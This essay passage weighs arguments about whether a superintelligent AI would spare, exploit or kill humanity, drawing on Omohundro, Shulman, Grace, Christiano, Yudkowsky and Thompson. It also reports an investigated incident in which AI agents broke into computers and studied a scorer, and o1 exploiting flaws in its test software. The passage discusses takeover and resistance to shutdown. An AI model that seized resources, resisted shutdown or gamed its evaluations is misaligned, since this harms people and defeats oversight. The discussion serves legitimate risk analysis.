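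The investigators did not pay for their computation either. METR took no payment for the work but estimates that it used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, mostly because it needed AI agents to read the transcripts. OpenAI still limited the investigators to 40 million tokens a minute at first, and later to 400 million. It also said that it could not feasibly recover the exact time of every action within its time and computing constraints.

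One incident is weak evidence about agents in general. METR attributes about 95 per cent of the agents involved to a single research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Because the seven hundred agents were mostly copies of the same model and read the same messages, their behaviour is closer to one decision than to seven hundred. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched. METR inferred their motives from their written reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack, did much of the analysis. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without a note.

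OpenAI set the agents' budgets and paid for whatever they used, so the incident cannot show how agents would behave if they managed their own money. An agent that could spend its savings on something else would have a reason to submit the answer it had after a few hours instead of studying the scorer for days. It would also have a reason to look for cheaper computation, and using someone else's unguarded computer would cost it very little. The incident cannot show which reason would matter more.

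## Arguments about a superintelligence and humanity

Conclusion (d) is that a very intelligent agent will leave unresisting humans alone. But people might resist a superintelligence by switching it off, cutting its power supply or building another AI to compete with it. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI has an urgent reason to act if its makers might shut it down or rewrite it at any moment.

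Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. He thinks an AI would find it easier to take people apart for materials than to monitor them closely enough to stop them from ever building a rival.

Resistance therefore gives an AI a reason to outsmart people even if they are much weaker, just as the agent in the worked example did best by outthinking a weak rival. If people do not resist, the AI can take the land and energy they use without having to outsmart them much. The cost of intelligence does not protect people in either case.

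In a comment under Soares's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation of AIs could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to leave humanity almost no chance of seriously inconveniencing it. If Christiano is right, people would pose little threat to such a civilisation, but it could still want the resources people use.

### Three different costs

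Suppose an AI mines copper, and a village stands above part of the seam. The AI faces three costs, which the debate often runs together:

- The cost of thinking about the villagers is what it takes to predict them and plan how to remove them.
- The cost of overcoming them is the energy and machinery needed to carry out that plan.
- The cost of sparing them is the copper left under their houses, plus any extra tunnelling and delay.

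The cost of intelligence includes only the cost of thinking. Suppose that thinking about the villagers costs an AI 2, overcoming them costs 5 and sparing them costs 30. An AI that cares nothing for them would remove them, because that costs only 7 in total. Thinking would have to cost more than 25 to change that choice. The villagers would also be safe if they had allies who raised the cost of overcoming them to 50, or if the AI valued their survival at 40, even if thinking were free.

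Sparing the villagers also takes thought, because the AI has to find out where they get their water to avoid poisoning it. If this takes more thought than removing them, the villagers are less safe when thinking uses more resources. Similarly, catching northern cod took less thought than setting a safe quota.

### Why an AI might want what people use

The standard case for expecting an AI to want more resources comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm. He uses "drives" for tendencies he expects in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless something counteracts them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot that only wants to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. More computing power would help it search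 for moves, and more money would buy chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. If others hold the resources, such a system might get them by trade, manipulation, theft or murder, depending on what works.

Omohundro's "resource balance principle" is that an agent should divide its resources, including the computation it gives to each process, so that the last unit of a resource adds as much in one use as in any other. The agent in the worked example divided its limited thinking in this way. An AI that follows the principle will use thought sparingly, but it will still take a resource that does not fight back if a little thought about it gains more than the same thought would elsewhere.

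Econlib (2016) published the same argument in terms of opportunity cost. An AI that wants only to make paperclips could use the atoms in people's bodies, so leaving people alive means "a number of foregone paperclips". Opportunity cost gave Ruth a reason to stop studying her seam, but here it gives the AI a reason not to leave people alive.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that many goals would lead an AI to try to take over the universe. She would like some good romance, and ruling the universe might help, but trying to take it over would require an absurd amount of effort for that goal. The same is true of most human goals. An AI might find the takeover easier, but Grace points out that it would have to be so much easier that a laughable plan became the best one. This objection depends on how hard it is to overcome people, so it gets weaker as AI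 systems become more capable.

Her other objections are about goals. An AI trying to win its current timed chess game has no reason to spend time gathering resources for future games. No real system can calculate the best action for its goal in every situation, because this would take too much computation. An AI might instead behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable without looking for every possible way to raise its profits. Grace thinks customers may prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer people who predictably follow the rules.

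Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, expects companies to keep training AIs for persistence, because an easygoing AI that cannot solve hard problems earns less than one that can. He describes a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test's own software, started the program itself and made it output the answer. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they broke into Hugging Face. Both cases support Yudkowsky on persistence, but persisting at an assigned task is very different from wanting all the energy of the Sun.

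### Whether a fight would be worth it

An AI may want resources that people hold and still have reason not to fight for them. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that an AI that might defeat humanity but cannot be confident of doing so has less reason to start a conflict, as well as less chance of winning one. Its decision depends on how the expected value of aggression compares with that of cooperation. Suppose victory is worth 100 to the AI, defeat nothing and cooperation 60. The AI should then attack only if its chance of winning is above 60 per cent.

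Grace gives reasons why this chance might be low at first. People are powerful mainly because they share what they learn and work together, so being somewhat cleverer than one person would not by itself make an AI a match for a society. She notes that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann involved. An AI of von Neumann's ability might gain more by selling its work than by building its own stock of knowledge and weapons.

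Christiano thinks that even weak AI systems might kill many people during a takeover, because they would lack the power to take over more gently. They might carry out threats to make people back down, or have no other reliable way to stop people from interfering. He thinks conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Going a couple of days faster adds almost nothing to what AIs as a group can obtain, but it could win one of them a much larger share. As with Tom's mine and the foreign fleets off Newfoundland, the danger to whatever lies in the way would come from the agent's rivals.

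### What people need

One popular argument for restraint is that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would not need the Earth. Yudkowsky replies with an analogy. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. Bernard Arnault, a French businessman, had a fortune of about $170 billion, and the same share of it would be $77. Arnault can easily afford to give a stranger $77, but he will not do so just because he is rich.

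The analogy assumes that the AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere or Dyson swarm). The Earth would then freeze unless the AI left a gap. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, considers a much smaller request. A person's body uses about 100 watts, so 8 billion people use 800 gigawatts. That is about 5 millionths of the sunlight reaching the Earth, or 2 parts in 10<sup>15</sup> (a million billion) of the Sun's output. The supplement answers that most people do not give the nearest anthill the trivial amount of sugar that would keep it well fed.

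The 800 gigawatts are the energy in people's food, not the energy needed to produce it. If crops turned 1 per cent of the sunlight falling on them into food, they would need a hundred times as much energy in sunlight. The table shows how the energy required grows, and its last column applies each share to Arnault's fortune.

| What the AI leaves for people | Gigawatts | Share of the Sun's output | Share of $170 billion |
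|---|---|---|---|
| Energy their bodies use | 800 | 2 in 10<sup>15</sup> | 0.04 cents |
| Sunlight for their crops, at 1% efficiency | 80,000 | 2 in 10<sup>13</sup> | 4 cents |
| All the sunlight that now reaches the Earth | 174 million | 4.5 in 10<sup>10</sup> | $77 |

Even the second row leaves out the climate. Most sunlight never reaches a crop, but it warms the land and oceans and drives the rain. An AI that left only enough light for farming would have to keep people in artificial surroundings, which would take more energy to build and run. If it wanted to leave people the Earth as it is, the third row would be closer to the energy it would have to give up.

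The AI would also have to work around people. According to the supplement, collectors between the Earth and the Sun would orbit faster than the Earth does, so it would be hard to keep a gap in them aligned with the Earth. The collectors would give off infrared radiation, which could cook the Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. Since the AI would start out on the Earth, it might want to use the oceans to cool its computers and the ground to build its first spacecraft. Leaving them alone would delay it while distant galaxies moved beyond its reach.

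Soares also points out that an AI can take both the Sun and the Earth. It would burn the plants and animals if they released more energy than it took to collect them. He recalls that the living matter on a square metre of the Earth holds about ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls there in a day, though he warns that he hasn't checked this for years. If the figure is right, the whole biosphere holds about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 0.0004 seconds. This fuel could speed up the AI's first days, but it would hardly matter afterwards.

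### Would slight concern be enough?

In his reply to Soares, Christiano guesses that killing humans could increase an AI's resources by only between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. The largest drawback of sparing them would probably be delay, because the fastest industrial growth would wreck the human habitat. He guesses that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI by more like a month than a year. For an AI with 10 billion years ahead of it, a month is about one part in 120 billion, which is within his range.

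Christiano argues that so little is at stake that even a tiny preference about humans would outweigh the resources. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on things such as preserving the environment and respecting gods they do not believe in. He thinks an AI's preferences are likely to be messy, as human ones are, and sees many ways it might come to care slightly about the civilisation that made it. But the AI could also have a slight preference against people, which would be just as decisive.

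Soares considers what an AI would do if it were completely indifferent to people, and he does not claim that an AI with some concern for them would kill them. He thinks that making an AI care even a little is almost as hard as making it fully share human values. He also suspects that an AI that cared slightly about something like humans might replace them with a version it preferred, just as people who decide to protect a wild place may alter it to suit their tastes.

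Christiano and Yudkowsky therefore agree more than their exchange suggests. Christiano accepts that an indifferent AI might kill people for their resources, though he thinks other routes to human extinction are more likely. Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie "if he wanted to", but says that whether he would depends almost entirely on that condition. They mainly disagree about whether an AI would come to care slightly about people without anyone managing to build that in. Both think sparing people would take few resources, so the amount required cannot settle the disagreement.

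Even those who expect some restraint still see a substantial risk of mass death. Christiano puts the chance of billions of deaths at about 50 per cent if AI systems take over. Another commenter under the post estimated the chance that a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) would kill more than 99 per cent of people after taking over. The commenter first put it at 50 per cent and later lowered it to about 20 per cent.

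*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes an outcome between extinction and human control. AIs that care slightly about people give them a tiny share of the available resources and keep the rest permanently. People might live well on their share because the AIs would have no use for them, and so no reason to treat them like factory-farmed animals. According to the essay, all this depends on the AIs having at least some concern for humanity.

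A commenter objected that an AI in a hurry might convert the Earth's living things into computers before saving anyone. The essay's author replied that an AI could store people digitally, or rebuild humanity later from genetic data and the internet's archives. The author conceded that rebuilding would preserve humanity's future, but everyone now alive would die. An AI that cares slightly about humanity may therefore preserve it in a way that uses few resources but that many people would not count as being spared.

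### What people could offer in return

An AI with no concern for people might still keep them around if they were useful. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* makes this case with a parable about bees. In 10,000 BC, some bees worry that humans will soon be powerful enough to wipe them out. They are right that humans will gain this power, but they overlook pollination, which gives people a reason to protect bees. The essay suggests that people might have similar value to an AI, perhaps by searching for things it wants or by training its robots.

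The essay adds that powerful species often avoid or ignore weaker ones. People could probably exterminate jellyfish but find it easier to swim away, and they hardly think about plankton. More capable AIs could either eliminate or avoid people with less effort, so the essay argues that there is no reason to expect greater capability to make elimination more likely.

This argument overlooks what the AI would gain by eliminating people. Suppose avoiding people uses 10 units of resources, while eliminating them uses 100 and frees 5. The AI does better to avoid them. If greater capability cuts the resources needed for each option to a hundredth, avoiding people uses 0.1 units, while eliminating them uses 1 and still frees 5. Eliminating them is now the better option, even though both requirements fell in the same proportion. Plankton are also a favourable example, because most people want nothing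 from them. The essay concedes that people have unintentionally done great harm to rainforest species, and that an AI might treat people the same way.

The bees' safety depends on pollination being hard to replace. Soares says that horse numbers fell dramatically once people had cars, and that the remaining horses survive because some people like them. He expects an AI to stop trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

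#### Comparative advantage

Economists answer part of this with the principle of comparative advantage, under which two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, while Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, each country ends up with 30 of each, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

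Trade saves Freedonia one hour. If seizing Sylvania's land would save two hours, even after counting the effort of seizing it, Freedonia would do better to take the land. Yudkowsky argues that the usual calculation assumes Sylvania's workers will continue to exist whatever happens. The calculation shows that trading with people is better than ignoring them, but not that it is better than replacing them.

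#### An economic model of restraint

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, tries to show that even an AI with no concern for people would often not take everything. In his model, an AI wants zinc and people produce it. The AI trades if people can punish theft and would lose less by punishing it than they would from the theft. Thompson then assumes that the AI is too strong to punish and considers three cases.

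In the first case, other AIs of equal strength control neighbouring areas. If the local AI steals everything, people move some of their zinc production to a rival that steals less. The local AI can instead "skim", taking little enough that people stay.

Suppose stealing everything brings in 100 this year but only 20 in each later year, while skimming brings in 60 every year. Skimming loses the AI 40 now and gains it 40 in every later year. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the AI's discount factor, which is the value it puts on a gain next year compared with the same gain now. In general, writing *S* for the first year's theft, *s* for later years' takings after a theft, *T* for skimming and *δ* for the discount factor, the AI skims if

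*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

With these numbers, it skims if *δ* is at least 0.5. At 0.9, skimming is worth 600 in total and stealing 280. At 0.3, skimming is worth about 86 and stealing about 109.

In the second case, a single AI is dominant, so people have nowhere to go. The same condition applies, because people who have lost everything have less reason or ability to produce zinc. The AI therefore taxes them and leaves enough for them to keep working if it is patient, but takes everything if it is impatient.

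In the third case, the AI gets only one opportunity to take from people and has no stake in what they produce later. People respond by making only enough zinc for themselves. The AI can ignore them or pay in advance for zinc they haven't made yet. If ignoring them is worth 30 to the AI and the zinc is worth 50, it will pay in advance as long as its discount factor is at least 0.6.

| Case | What a patient AI does | What an impatient AI does |
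|---|---|---|
| Rival AIs | Skims, and people stay | Takes everything once, then people move and lose less |
| One dominant AI with a lasting stake | Taxes people every year | Takes everything every year |
| No lasting stake | Pays people in advance | Ignores people, who stay at subsistence |

Thompson says that people become worse off from each case to the next. The decline is clearest between the first two, because people robbed by a dominant AI cannot escape to a milder one. The third case is less clear, because people live at subsistence if the AI is impatient but get the full benefit of trade if it is patient, which is their best outcome in the model.

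In all three cases, the AI holds back because it wants things that people have yet to produce. Thompson writes that an AI cannot steal what does not yet exist, but the land, sunlight and atoms that people use already exist, and people cannot withhold them by refusing to work. If the AI wanted the ground under the zinc works more than the zinc, neither its patience nor an offer to work on credit would help the people.

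An AI's patience could even make people less safe. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, and in his model this protects people. But Grace argues that an AI has a reason to take over the universe only if it cares a lot about the distant future. Patience may lead an AI to keep people productive if it needs their labour, but it gives the AI more reason to seize the Earth if it wants the planet's matter. Thompson also sets a low standard for avoiding catastrophe. He compares the dominant AI to a slave-owner who would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output.

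### When thinking about people is too expensive

Most of the reasons to expect restraint do not depend on the cost of thinking.

| Reason to expect restraint | What it depends on | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI might lose a conflict (Shulman) | Cost of overcoming people | A much stronger AI |
| Taking over is a poor way to reach most goals (Grace) | Cost of overcoming people, and the AI's goals | A much stronger AI with long-term goals |
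| People need only a tiny share of resources (Christiano) | Cost of sparing people, and slight concern for them | Complete indifference |
| People are useful (the bee parable, Thompson) | What the AI wants and can get elsewhere | A better replacement |
| People have too little to be worth the attention (Thompson) | Cost of thinking and of stealing, and how little people have | Cheaper thinking, or a use for their land |

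The last row, from a footnote in Thompson's paper, is the closest any of these writers comes to conclusion (d). If people produce almost nothing beyond what they need, the AI ignores them because it can use its energy, computation and attention better elsewhere. They would be like the small resource in the worked example, which became worth taking once thinking cost a tenth as much. To stay safe, people would also have to stay poor and live on land that the AI did not want.

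In another footnote, Thompson gives the computation that thinking requires as a reason for trade. An AI that could be designing spacecraft may leave zinc mining to people rather than spend computation on it. This gives people a role for as long as the AI's thinking is scarce. The AI needs them much less once it can run another copy of itself with few resources, or build a simple machine that mines zinc with almost no thought.

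One commenter on Soares's post argues that a superintelligence's thinking would take very little energy, and that several superintelligent police for every person would need little compared with the person's own body. If each used 50 watts, two for every person would need 800 gigawatts, as much as everyone's bodies use now. If thinking took that little energy, the energy required would not keep an AI away from people. The AI would also have little reason to kill them as a threat, because watching them would take almost no energy.
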